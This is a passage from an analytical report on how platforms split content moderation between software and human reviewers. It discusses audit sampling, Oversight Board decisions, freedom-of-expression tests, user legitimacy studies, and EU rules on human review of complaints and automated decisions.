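For 2,000 removals at a precision of 65%, this comes to about 2 percentage points, which is good enough for a figure covering the whole platform. The sample is much less informative about particular languages. Divided equally among 50 languages, it provides 40 removals for each:

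| Removals sampled | Reported for | Removals in each group | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | The whole platform | 2,000 | 2 points |
| 2,000 | Each of 50 languages | 40 | 15 points |
| 17,500 | Each of 50 languages | 350 | 5 points |

With a margin of 15 points, a measured precision of 65% could mean that anywhere from a fifth to half of the removals in a language are wrong. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes 17,500 judgements. At ten minutes each, 17 people could make them in a month, or 34 people if two judged each post. That is a small team for a large platform, but the platform would need to find qualified people in all 50 languages.

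Auditors have to set a quota for each language, because a simple random sample of 17,500 removals would include only about 18 in a language that accounts for 0.1% of the total. If the quotas are equal, auditors weight each language's result by its share of removals to get a figure for the whole platform.

Auditing posts left up takes more work because so few of them are violations, about one in a thousand on the invented platform. A random sample of 2,000 would contain two violations on average, and about one sample in eight would contain none. Auditors would need to read about 95,000 posts to estimate the number of missed violations to within 20%.

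They can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from posts with higher scores and weighting the results to correct for this. On Twitter, Tonneau and colleagues found about half of all hateful tweets among the 3.2% that a classifier scored highest. If the invented platform's missed violations were distributed in a similar way, a sample of 5,000 posts from the top 3% would contain about 85 of them, and 5,000 from the rest would contain about three. The audit would give a fair estimate of the missed violations with high scores, but a very uncertain estimate of those with low scores.

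Coded language is likely to fall into that second group. After Meta's systems missed the Polish post about curtains, the Oversight Board urged platforms to audit how well their software handles coded references. Random sampling is inefficient for this. People who know the slang can instead collect or write test posts, including harmless uses of the same words, and check how the software handles them. Such a test doesn't measure the platform's error rate, but it can show which terms the software misjudges before anyone is hurt.

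### When the user stands to lose a whole account

The case for a personal hearing is strongest for account bans, but outside review of them barely functions. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review the content in fewer than 150. In most of the other cases, the platforms would not or could not supply the post that led to the ban.

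The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published in June, was its first decision on a permanent ban. In 2025, Meta had disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, and then referred the case to the Board along with five of the account's posts. Two showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. A third directed a sexual slur at her, a fourth used an anti-gay slur against politicians, and the last showed a couple apparently engaged in a sex act and called for their deportation.

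The Board agreed with Meta about all five posts and about the ban, because the two bullseye images were credible threats to the journalist's life. But it found that Meta had not reviewed either threat promptly. The journalist had to complain to employees she knew, who escalated the matter twice. Meta removed only the post with the sexual slur after the first review, and found the threats in the second. The Board wrote that a victim without such contacts would have had no recourse.

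The Board thought the delay was also unfair to the account's owner, since earlier action might have given him a chance to change his behaviour. Meta had restricted the account ten times, but only by stopping it from broadcasting live. Instagram has no temporary suspension between that restriction and a permanent ban.

More than 750 people and organisations sent comments that met the Board's terms. Most were users who said they didn't understand why Meta had banned them or that the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others said they had lost accounts after being hacked, or had appeals rejected within moments. These reports are unverified and come from people who chose to write, so they can't show how often bans are mistaken. But they do describe an appeals process that many users experience as entirely automatic.

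The Board responded that an appeal is not effective if it puts the same decision through the same automated process. It said users should be able to give written reasons, which AI may help assess, but called for "prioritizing human review in edge cases". This matters most for bans after a single violation, because one software error is enough to take away the user's account. The Board also wants platforms to publish the number of bans under each rule, broken down by region and language. Because the case was a pilot, the Board presented these as guiding principles for the industry and made no formal recommendations to Meta.

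The Board did not define an edge case. If a platform identifies edge cases by the software's confidence, a confident mistake will never reach a person. Griffin and Stallman's proposal avoids this by giving human review to anyone who loses an account, apart from narrow exceptions such as spam and duplicates. Those exceptions save reviewers a great deal of work. TikTok removed about 148 million fake accounts worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. If the owners of just 1% of them appealed, reviewers would face 16,000 cases a day. But the exceptions exclude real users whom the software mistakes for spammers, so the platform should regularly have people audit a random sample of its spam bans.

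## What does each division of labour do to freedom of expression?

A count of wrong removals gives a deleted joke the same weight as deleted evidence of a war crime. Human rights law provides a way to weigh such losses. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that most states have joined, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information, so it covers readers as well as authors. A state may restrict that freedom only if it meets three conditions:

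- Legality: a public rule must provide for the restriction and be clear enough for people to know in advance what they may not say.
- Legitimate aim: the restriction must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
- Necessity and proportionality: no milder measure would achieve the aim, and the loss of expression is not out of proportion to the benefit.

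The treaty binds only states, but its standards apply to platforms through the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights of 2011, under which companies have a responsibility to respect human rights and to help remedy the harm they cause. The principles are not binding law, but Meta committed itself to them in 2021, and the Oversight Board applies the Article 19 test to Meta's decisions. By contrast, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Content Moderation and the First Amendment* (2026) explains that the US Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform's algorithmic ranking of posts is itself speech. That holding protects platforms from government interference but does not protect users from the platforms' decisions.

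### Four arrangements under the test

Whether a restriction has a legitimate aim depends on the rule, not on who applies it. Legality, which requires that people can foresee what will be restricted, is harder to satisfy with software because platforms publish their rules but not the thresholds at which software removes a post. When Meta lowered its thresholds for posts from Israel and Gaza in 2023, its software began removing more posts that complied with the hate speech rules. Users could not have foreseen this by reading the rules, which had not changed. Human review only partly solves the problem, since reviewers also work from internal guidance that users never see.

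The arrangements differ most in proportionality. Take the 139,500 posts that the classifier flags each day on the invented platform, of which 49,500 are harmless. Suppose that each would get 1,000 views, half of them in the first three hours, and that a reviewer reaches every post after three hours and misjudges 10% of both kinds. The daily losses would be:

| Arrangement | Views that harmless posts lose | Views that flagged violations get |
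|---|---|---|
| Software blocks the post at upload until a person decides | 5.0 million | 9.0 million |
| Software removes the post once it is live, then a person checks | 27.2 million | 4.5 million |
| A person decides before any removal | 2.5 million | 49.5 million |
| Software decides alone | 49.5 million | None |

Reviewing posts before removing them restricts authors the least, but it is the worst option for anyone a post attacks. It suits insults and disputed political claims, where a few hours' exposure does little damage. Removing a live post before review is proportionate when harm builds up quickly and a human reviewer is certain to check the decision. Without that certainty, the software's decision may never be checked. The Oversight Board also points out that software can record violations so quickly that an account collects enough penalties to be disabled before its owner has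 had a chance to object.

Letting software decide alone is hardest to justify, because the Covenant also entitles people to an effective remedy when someone violates their rights. A platform could still defend it for bulk spam, where a mistake usually suppresses little expression, as long as users can get mistakes corrected.

Blocking at upload looks like a good compromise in the table, which leaves out how long posts would be held. Each day, people would need permission to publish 49,500 harmless posts, and a three-hour delay could make a warning about a police charge at a demonstration useless.

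### Filtering as prior restraint

Lawyers call a measure that stops speech before publication a prior restraint. The classic example is a censor who must approve a newspaper before it goes to print. Courts tend to distrust prior restraint more than punishment after publication, because the public never sees what the censor stopped and cannot judge the decision. Vargas (2025), in *The digital prior restraints*, describes the same objection to upload filters. Copyright holders and governments fighting terrorism have demanded or encouraged these filters, while civil society groups, academics and the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression have opposed them.

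Emma Llansó argues in *No amount of “AI” in content moderation will solve filtering’s prior-restraint problem* (2020) that greater accuracy would not remove the objection that filtering is a prior restraint on speech. Even a filter that applied every rule correctly would inspect everyone's posts before they could be published. It would also block the posts that show a rule to be a bad one. For example, Meta changed its ban on hostage videos after families had begun to share them, and a perfect filter would have hidden those videos from everyone.

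The objection carries more weight when a government prompts the filtering. Britain's Online Safety Bill contained a duty on platforms to prevent users from encountering certain illegal content. It did not expressly require algorithmic screening, but Open Rights Group's *Online Safety Bill Advice* (2023) pointed out that the Bill assumed platforms would use it. A company that filters voluntarily is not a state censor, but the difference matters less to users who have nowhere else to reach the same audience.

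Known images of child sexual abuse are the clearest exception. Sharing them with the public is unlawful whoever does it, and a person has already judged the file, so the software is enforcing that decision rather than guessing about new speech. New America's *The Limitations of Automated Tools in Content Moderation*, a think tank's review from about 2019, adds a technical reason: developers have large collections of such material and clear criteria for what belongs in them. The review puts copyright in the same group, but a correct copyright match doesn't prove that a post is unlawful, because a critic may lawfully use a clip from a film. Context also matters for terrorist videos, since a news programme may need to show part of one. The case for blocking without review is therefore good only when a file is illegal in every context and the list of known files is accurate.

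The legal category also gives too much importance to the moment of publication. Bluesky's software usually labels pornography about seven seconds after a post appears. If a platform removed posts that fast, they would technically have been published, but hardly anyone would have seen them. The author has more reason to care how much of the audience is still there when a person reconsiders the decision.

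### Does scale justify automating judgement?

Platforms usually defend automation by pointing to the volume of posts. *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable* (Gillespie, 2018) quotes a Twitter executive as saying that at the company's size, a one-in-a-million chance comes up 500 times a day. Even if 99.999% of tweets posed no risk to anyone, the other 5,000 a day might.

Tarleton Gillespie, who studies how platforms govern speech, argues in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* that even if platforms could automate moderation effectively, it is not clear that they should. A classifier predicts how past reviewers would have ruled, which doesn't settle whether a community ought to tolerate a certain kind of insult. People may reasonably want to argue about that with someone who can be persuaded.

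The volume of posts also justifies less automation than platforms suggest. Software has to do most of the searching, because nobody can read billions of posts. But if language were no obstacle, about ten reviewers could check every removal that Meta's software makes in the EU for hateful conduct, bullying and incitement. In those categories, volume is a reason to detect posts automatically, but not to let software make the final decision.

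The best argument against Gillespie's caution is that slow or weak enforcement also silences people. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told the Oversight Board that sexual deepfakes of women in politics are meant to attack their presence in positions of authority. A councillor who closes her account after being targeted this way no longer speaks on the platform, even though no moderator removed anything she wrote. The Board also cites a report that an 18-year-old woman in Kohistan, Pakistan, was shot dead by her father and uncle after an altered photograph of her with a man went viral. Article 19 allows restrictions that protect the rights of others, and a platform that let such images spread while they awaited review would be neglecting those rights.

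This is a good reason to let software hide some posts immediately, but a weaker reason to replace human reviewers, because harassers change their language to avoid detection. The Wilson Center, a think tank in Washington, considers coded language the greatest obstacle to detecting attacks on women online. To protect women, a platform needs both software to handle the volume of posts and reviewers who know the current slang.

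### One model or thousands of reviewers

Large groups of reviewers are inconsistent. Two people who read the same policy in a hurry can reach opposite decisions, as Meta's reviewers did on the Pakistani politician's speech. Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* reports that OpenAI promised "more consistent labeling" when it promoted GPT-4 for moderation. Consistency helps with legality, since people can predict a rule's effect only if a platform applies it the same way each time.

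But a consistent system also repeats its mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 people post the same harmless joke about a minister. If each copy goes to a different reviewer and each reviewer has a 10% chance of misreading it, about 900 copies stay up. If a single model with the same 10% chance of misreading the joke judges them all, there is a 90% chance that every copy stays up and a 10% chance that none does. The average is 900 copies in both cases, but the separate reviewers would almost never remove the joke from public debate altogether.

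A repeated mistake has the advantage that engineers can find its cause and fix it once. In the breast cancer case on Instagram, the Oversight Board told Meta to get better at detecting text in images. Meta deployed the change in July 2021, about nine months after the post. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change sent an additional 2,500 posts to human reviewers instead of letting software remove them.

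That is about 83 posts a day, or a fifth of one reviewer's work at 400 judgements a day, which is trivial for a company of Meta's size. The number includes every post a person reviewed, whether or not it stayed up, so it doesn't show how much health information the repair saved. It does show that a company can add human reviewers where context matters most without having them check everything else. But it took a complaint to an outside body to get the problem noticed, and the repair covered only one subject.

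### Who bears the errors?

An average error rate hides the fact that some people run into the same mistake repeatedly, and one reason is the language they use. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), a post for EFF, cites internal Meta documents, leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, which showed that the company's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. This probably means that 77% of the Arabic posts it deleted were harmless, not that it deleted 77% of all harmless Arabic posts. The finding is several years old and concerns classifiers, not LLMs, but researchers in the region still report excessive removals.

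AI moderation has further problems in languages with little training data. York and McSherry cite research published in 2025 by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili. Companies had hired too few annotators who spoke these languages, and the languages were changing. LLMs may help because they can apply some of what they have learned from other languages, but the Oversight Board doubts that a model trained mainly on text machine-translated from English will understand humour in a language such as Amharic. It warns companies not to judge performance by tests in which English dominates.

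Satirists are at risk because a joke about hatred often uses the words of the people it mocks. Sexual and gender minorities face a related problem. New America describes how an outdated Twitter algorithm treated hashtags such as #gay and #bisexual as potentially offensive and left posts containing them out of search results. Meanwhile, white supremacists were using company names such as "Google" in place of ethnic slurs, so filters that relied on particular words could suppress harmless speech and miss abuse.

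*Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook removed, cites research in which political conservatives, transgender users and African Americans reported more moderation than other users. This does not by itself prove that moderators make more mistakes with these groups, because groups may differ in how often they break a rule. A platform would have to measure precision for each group to check, which is difficult when it does not know who belongs to each group, and often it should not know.

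People who document atrocities may suffer the least visible losses. A video of a massacre can look the same whether a perpetrator posts it as propaganda or a witness posts it as evidence. In the first of the two EFF posts, York and McSherry cite 2019 work by EFF, Witness and Syrian Archive on how rules against extremist content affect human rights documentation. They also quote a 2020 warning from Human Rights Watch that nobody can know how much evidence of serious crimes is disappearing. Blocking at upload makes this worse, because no viewer has had a chance to save a copy. A platform could reduce the loss by storing blocked footage in a secure archive and letting investigators request it, even if there are good reasons not to show it to the public.

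In all of these cases, the mistake is hard to see in a platform-wide average, and ordinary reviewers often find it hard to recognise. For example, sending an Amharic joke to a human reviewer helps only if the reviewer understands Amharic humour.

### Who controls the model?

Moving decisions from thousands of people to one model also changes who has power over speech. According to *KI-Moderation bei Meta*, the German blog Blogspan's summary of the *Financial Times* report, Meta's shift to LLMs covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads. If the model misreads a dialect or a political slogan, a user who switches between these services may meet the same error.

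Using an LLM also makes it easier to apply political pressure unnoticed. To make thousands of contractors stricter towards a government's critics, a company would have to send them new instructions, and any of them could tell a journalist. With an LLM, a few employees could change the prompt or the training data. Gorwa et al. (2020) warned that automation could make moderation more opaque and obscure the political nature of decisions about speech.

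Recent examples show how hard it is for outsiders to work out why an account was restricted. Key4biz's *Meta affida la moderazione dei social all'intelligenza artificiale*, an Italian summary of the *Guardian*'s report, describes the suspension of the American protest account "No Kings" on the eve of the midterm elections, and restrictions on profiles linked to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during his campaign. The accounts could have broken a rule, been restricted through a software error or been the target of mass complaints. Nothing in the report shows that a government asked for the restrictions, but without records of who or what made each decision, nobody outside Meta can rule that out.

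A model is easier to test for political bias than a workforce. An auditor could write 1,000 pairs of posts that differ only in the party they criticise, run them through the system after every change and compare the results. Human reviewers would soon recognise such a test, and a year later different people would be doing the job. But the auditor needs access to the system the platform uses, and Kayyali writes that platforms have frequently refused to give details of their automation or made misleading statements about it. A single model is more dangerous to freedom of expression than a divided workforce if it is kept secret, but may be less dangerous if independent researchers can test it.

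Competition would also limit the danger, but laws can weaken competition. Maurel (2019) warned in *Automatic filtering and freedoms* that requiring platforms to filter could strengthen the largest companies and make it harder to return to a less centralised internet. Smaller platforms often have to use off-the-shelf tools, which New America found less reliable than the systems large companies build. If many of them use the same tool, users will face the same errors on each of those sites. In the United States, possible ways to limit the *Moody* ruling include treating platforms as state actors or common carriers, or denying First Amendment protection to monopolists' editorial choices. The writer at the Volokh Conspiracy considers the exception for monopolists the strongest of these but is inclined to reject it because he distrusts ad hoc exceptions.

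### What EFF and the Oversight Board want

EFF accepts that automated moderation is permanent, but it wants software to help human moderators, not replace them. York and McSherry see a real benefit in sparing people from horrific material, though they note that the workers who train the models have to look at it too. They also say AI could become precise enough to reduce both wrong removals and missed violations. But they cite a 2025 declaration in which free-expression experts from the UN, the OSCE, the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights warned that AI moderation can lead to excessive removals, discrimination and censorship.

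Their eight recommendations include telling users when software made a decision, auditing the software for bias and having people decide appeals promptly. They ask lawmakers not to require automated moderation, directly or in effect, and not to dictate design choices that favour or disfavour particular expression. They also endorse the Santa Clara Principles, a set of civil society standards under which a company may use software to remove posts, with or without human review, if it has high enough confidence in the software's quality and accuracy.

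The principle is more permissive than the first recommendation. If software may only help people decide, as in the recommendation, a person must approve every removal, and on the invented platform flagged violations would get 49.5 million views a day while they waited. If high confidence is enough, as in the principle, software can remove spam and known illegal images by itself, but somebody has to define "sufficiently high". The two are compatible only if the recommendation applies to decisions that require judgement and the principle to the rest. EFF does not expect perfection in either case. Before the 2026 American elections, McSherry (2026) wrote in *Social Media When Elections Are Close* that perfect moderation at scale was impossible but that powerful platforms still had to try to come reasonably close.

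The Oversight Board is more hopeful about AI. In its earlier paper, it accepted that automation is essential for detecting violations and works for a large portion of moderation. But it said that relying on automation alone could interfere disproportionately with expression when the technology is limited in its ability to assess context. It preferred labelling some manipulated media to removing it, because labels let viewers reach their own conclusions.

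In March 2026, Meta announced its plan for more advanced AI. The Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, responded in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They saw potential for fewer wrong removals, better explanations to users, detection on a scale that people cannot match, less exposure of reviewers to odious material and better moderation in languages with few resources. The Board had been asking for several of these since it began.

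The co-chairs also had reservations about AI, which still struggled with sarcasm, humour and coded language and might fail to keep up with a fast-moving crisis. They were concerned that LLMs would in effect decide what people may say without human rights at the core of those decisions. They asked Meta to explain how it aligns its models with human rights standards, to audit the models' performance and retrain them with human input, and to publish test results for different cultures and conflict zones. They argued that moderation needs independent oversight whether people or AI carry it out. The Board has an interest in this recommendation because it offered to do some of the assessment, but the fact that Meta has not published its test results is reason enough for outside assessment.

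EFF and the Board therefore disagree mainly about appeals. EFF wants a person to decide each one, while the Board would let AI help, giving priority to human review in edge cases. Judging by the evidence about hurried reviewers, requiring a person to sign off on every appeal guarantees little unless that person has the time and knowledge to disagree with the software.

### Do users accept a person's decision more readily?

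A correct decision can leave the people it affects unconvinced. Researchers have tested whether users see human moderation as more legitimate, meaning they accept the moderator's right to decide.

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users four decisions each, on posts chosen because people disagreed about them. The researchers randomly varied the outcome and told participants that a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users had made the decision. Participants' answers to five questions about trust, fairness and authority gave each process a score between 5 and 25.

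Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. Algorithms scored 0.8 points lower than contractors, but that gap could be due to chance. When participants compared the processes directly, 51% rated the algorithm the most impartial, while 9% chose the contractor. Many worried that a single contractor would apply personal beliefs. Agreement with the outcome mattered most. Each additional point of agreement raised the score by almost 1.9, about as much as replacing an algorithm with an expert panel.

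Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, removed the influence of the outcome by telling participants to suppose that they disagreed with it. In the summer of 2023, 3,000 Americans rated different bodies that might decide whether a post was harmfully misleading. On a scale from 1 to 7, the estimated ratings were:

| Who decides | Legitimacy |
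|---|---|
| Three experts in the subject | 4.17 |
| Three professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Three journalists | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced jury of three | 3.61 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

Participants rated the algorithm barely above a coin flip. They preferred experts and juries, but the experiment did not include ordinary reviewers. They rated a nationally representative jury as highly as the experts when it had 30 members who had passed a knowledge test and discussed the case. People seem to value knowledge and deliberation, and a contractor with 72 seconds per post can offer neither. Republicans trusted experts less than Democrats did, but still rated them above a basic jury of laypeople.

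Other experiments suggest that attitudes depend on the task. *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*, an American survey experiment, found that people supported and trusted AI least when it replaced human judgement in content moderation, out of a range of uses that included military drones. Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment* reports a Cornell experiment in which nearly 400 people used a simulated social network. They questioned AI moderators more than human ones only when it was unclear whether a comment was harassment. Penn State reports another experiment in which people's trust depended on whether they were thinking of machines as accurate and objective or as unable to judge nuance.

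*Common sense or censorship* (Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues, 2021) tested how 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal reacted to the deletion of hate speech and profanity. Participants considered algorithmic moderators more transparent than human ones, especially when nobody explained the removal. Referring people to the community guidelines made them trust the moderator less and see the outcome as less fair.

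All of these studies measured opinions, mostly those of bystanders. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined how users behaved after having their own posts removed. It covered 11.8 million moderation events involving 9.3 million Reddit users between 2021 and 2025. Users were more likely to keep posting without further violations after a removal by a bot than after one by a named moderator or a shared "modteam" account. They were also less likely to cut back sharply on posting, which the researchers treated as self-censorship. Such cutbacks were most likely after removals by shared accounts.

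Bots may not be the cause of this, because moderators did not assign cases at random. Bots probably handle many simple breaches, such as a missing tag in a title, which a user can correct in seconds. The researchers also identified bots by looking for "bot" or "auto" in the username, so they will have misclassified some accounts. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that bots always discourage speech more than human moderators do. A user who can see which rule applied and how to comply may accept a bot's decision, but someone who has lost a post over a disputed joke is more likely to want a person who will listen.

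## What does the law require a person to do?

None of the main moderation laws in the EU, Britain, India or the United States requires a person to check every automated removal. Several set deadlines, which encourage platforms to let software act first, and several require human oversight later. Enarsson (2025), in *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised*, compared recent EU laws and concluded that they in effect require a mix of automation and human oversight, because platforms must both act quickly and consider context.

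### The Digital Services Act, stage by stage

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), platforms are under pressure to act quickly because they can become liable for leaving up illegal posts they know about. A platform counts as knowing about a post if a user's notice shows that it is illegal and a diligent platform could see this without a detailed legal examination. The Act sets no fixed number of hours for removing a post and, as Sekwenz and colleagues note, imposes no general duty to monitor what users upload.

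The Council of the European Union (2022) published the adopted text, which deals with automation mainly by making platforms disclose it:

- In its terms and conditions, a platform must explain how it uses algorithms and human review in moderation (Article 14).
- When somebody reports a post as illegal, the platform must decide in a timely, diligent and non-arbitrary way, and tell that person if it used automation (Article 16).
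- When it restricts a post or an account, it must give the user specific reasons, including whether software found the post or played a part in the decision (Article 17). This applies even if the platform only shows the post to fewer people, but not if the post is bulk commercial spam.
- At least once a year, it must publish what its software is for, how accurate it is and how often it may be wrong (Article 15). The largest platforms must break the accuracy figures down by EU language (Article 42).

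The Act sets no minimum accuracy and no formula for measuring it, so the recall of 0.0015 that YouTube reported for users' videos doesn't by itself break the disclosure rule.

Under Article 12 of the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must give users a way to contact them that does not rely solely on automated tools. Under Article 20, qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints. Users have at least six months to complain, free of charge, about a decision to remove a post, leave it up, reduce its reach or suspend an account. Most companies with fewer than 50 employees are exempt from the duty to handle complaints.

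Software may therefore reject a report by itself, but if the person who made the report complains, qualified staff must have some part in handling the complaint. If a platform in the EU automatically closed both a report and the appeal, as Meta did with the fake nude of an Indian public figure, it would struggle to show that it had handled the report diligently. Closing the appeal automatically would be even harder to defend, unless staff were supervising the system.

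### Does a person have to see each complaint?

Article 20(6) requires suitably qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, and it bars platforms from making those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". Lawyers disagree about whether this means a person has to look at every complaint.

In their Verfassungsblog article, Griffin and Stallman argue that it is enough for people to supervise the system. They give the same policy reasons as the case for auditing, but they also rely on the Act's wording. Supervision can mean a higher-level role than examining each case. Recital 58, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to complaint-handling systems that "are subject to human review where automated means are used", so the review applies to the systems rather than to individual complaints. They also point out that the Act contains almost nothing on moderators' pay, training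 or working conditions, which would be a strange omission if the law depended on a huge workforce reading every complaint.

The text also supports the rival reading, that a person must take part in each decision. Article 20(6) applies to "the decisions", which the preceding paragraph shows are the reasoned decisions that platforms send to individual users. If auditing a sample were enough, the ban on deciding solely by automated means would add little to the requirement of supervision. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it.

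Germany's 2021 law on copyright and online platforms requires impartial natural persons to decide complaints about blocked uploads. The Digital Services Act is worded much more loosely, which suggests that its drafters wanted to leave platforms some choice.

TikTok received 15.4 million EU complaints in the second half of 2025. If Griffin and Stallman are right, software could decide them all while experts audited samples. If a person must see each one, TikTok needs between 210 and 1,750 reviewers, depending on how carefully they look. Alternatively, software could grant the clearly justified complaints and people could decide the rest. TikTok upheld its original decision in 53.8% of cases, so people would have had about 8.3 million complaints to decide, which would take about 110 reviewers for a quick look and 940 for a careful one. Strictly, this would still break a rule that a person must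 see every complaint, because software alone would grant some. The users whose complaints it granted would have no reason to object, but anyone who had reported a restored post might.

The volume of complaints is a weak argument against the stricter reading. According to heise online's *50 million times right*, users filed 165 million complaints in the Act's first two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of the decisions. Complaints averaged around 226,000 a day across all platforms, so about 4,700 reviewers could spend ten minutes on each. A better argument, from Griffin and Stallman, is the evidence that hurried reviewers approve whatever the software did.

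On the wording alone, the stricter reading is more convincing for complaints that a platform rejects. If an LLM writes the rejection and nobody reads it, the decision seems to rest on automation alone. But Article 20(6) does not require a reviewer to start from scratch. An LLM could summarise the complaint and draft an answer, provided that somebody qualified has the time and authority to change it.

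### What regulators have done about complaints

The European Commission had a chance to clarify the rule in its case against Meta. In October 2025, it took the preliminary view that Meta did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The case ended without a fine. On 30 November 2026, the Commission announced that it had made a set of promises by Meta legally binding, with four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

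The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that users who complain will get a text box to explain their case and can attach up to three files. They will be able to reach the option to report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and Meta will stop urging them to consult a lawyer first. Easier reporting will probably bring in more reports, and because Meta must still decide them promptly, it could come to rely more on software.

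The commitments give users a way to explain themselves but do not guarantee that a person will read the explanation. Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that Martha Dimitratou, who runs Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to disclose who will examine the evidence and what part automation will play. She also wants the Commission to press for deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions. The Commission told Stroebele Romero that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant with every rule on reporting content. The Commission had no other open case on Meta's content moderation and complaint procedures.

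Meta's current practice is unclear. In March 2026 it said that people would keep a central role in appeals against disabled accounts. In October, taz's *Zensur auf Meta-Plattformen* reported that Meta says it reviews appeals automatically. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* reports that the German news site netzpolitik.org asked Meta that month whether it guaranteed human oversight of appeals, and received no answer to that question. Automatic review would break Article 20(6) if the article requires a person to take part in each decision. On Griffin and Stallman's reading, it could be lawful, but only if qualified staff really supervised it, which Meta would have to show.

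The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a written question from 2026, challenged the Commission to explain how it checks that platforms do not decide complaints by automated means alone. In May 2026, Repro Uncensored, the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom and several affected organisations sued Meta in the Netherlands over transparency, accountability and discrimination. The case could let a court rule on how Meta handles appeals.

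The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, suggests how regulators might approach human review, although it concerned other rules. The fine was partly for the blue checkmarks that X sold as a sign of verification. *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports the Commission's calculation that X's staff spent an average of only 53 to 79 seconds on each application, too little to verify anyone's identity. A reviewer with 400 posts to judge in a day has about as long for each. Checking an identity is a different task from judging a post, but the decision shows that the Commission is willing to examine how long a human check takes as well as whether it happens.

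The other decision came from Denmark and concerned an EU regulation that protects platforms' business users. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The Competition Council rules against Meta* (2026) reports that Meta suspended a business user without giving proper reasons and had no effective way to handle complaints. Meta had not answered the user's repeated requests, and the Competition Council treated this silence as a decision that Meta was responsible for. If regulators took the same view of the Digital Services Act, a platform could not avoid its duties by leaving a complaint unanswered in an automated system.

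### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Data protection law can require human involvement even before anyone complains. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A platform may make such decisions if a contract with the user requires them, if the user explicitly consents, or if the law authorises them with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the user must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

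Adding a token reviewer doesn't exempt a decision from the rule. EU data protection authorities have advised that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for banks. It held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, a classifier's score could count as the decision if reviewers nearly always follow it. But reviewers might nearly always agree with the software just because it is accurate. A platform could use planted errors to show that its reviewers overrule the software when it is wrong.

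*Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META* (Stolle, 2024) describes how a court applied Article 22 to moderation. In 2021, Meta removed several of a politician's posts, put warnings on his Facebook page and secretly reduced the page's reach. It could show human involvement in only one of these sanctions. In June 2024, the Ghent Court of Appeal ruled that Article 22 applied to the reduced reach, which seriously affected him because he depended on the page to spread his political messages. The removals and warnings did not affect him seriously enough for it to apply. Meta could not use its contract with him to justify reducing the page's reach, since no person had been involved and he had no way to contest it.

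The court awarded damages, partly for the extra advertising he had bought to reach his own followers. It found that the removals were also unlawful because Meta's privacy policy mentioned "automated processing" but did not properly tell users that software was making decisions about them. The judges stressed that their ruling did not automatically extend to other cases.

Some lawyers think that Article 22 covers ordinary removals too, because each one enforces the platform's contract with the user and so has a legal effect. Even if they're right, the Digital Services Act arguably authorizes automated removals and provides the necessary safeguards by requiring platforms to give reasons and handle complaints. Either way, a platform doesn't need a person to approve an ordinary removal in advance. Suspending an account or hiding a politician's page is riskier, and a platform that does either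 automatically should at least let the user reach a person who can reverse the decision.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that a platform could rely on a contract to justify a fully automated decision even if a person could have made the same decision. Britain has already changed its version of the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most significant decisions to be fully automated, but people must still be able to contest them and obtain human intervention. The EU's AI Act adds little, because its duty of human oversight covers only high-risk systems, and its list of those systems does not include content moderation.

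### Terrorist content, copyright and upload filters

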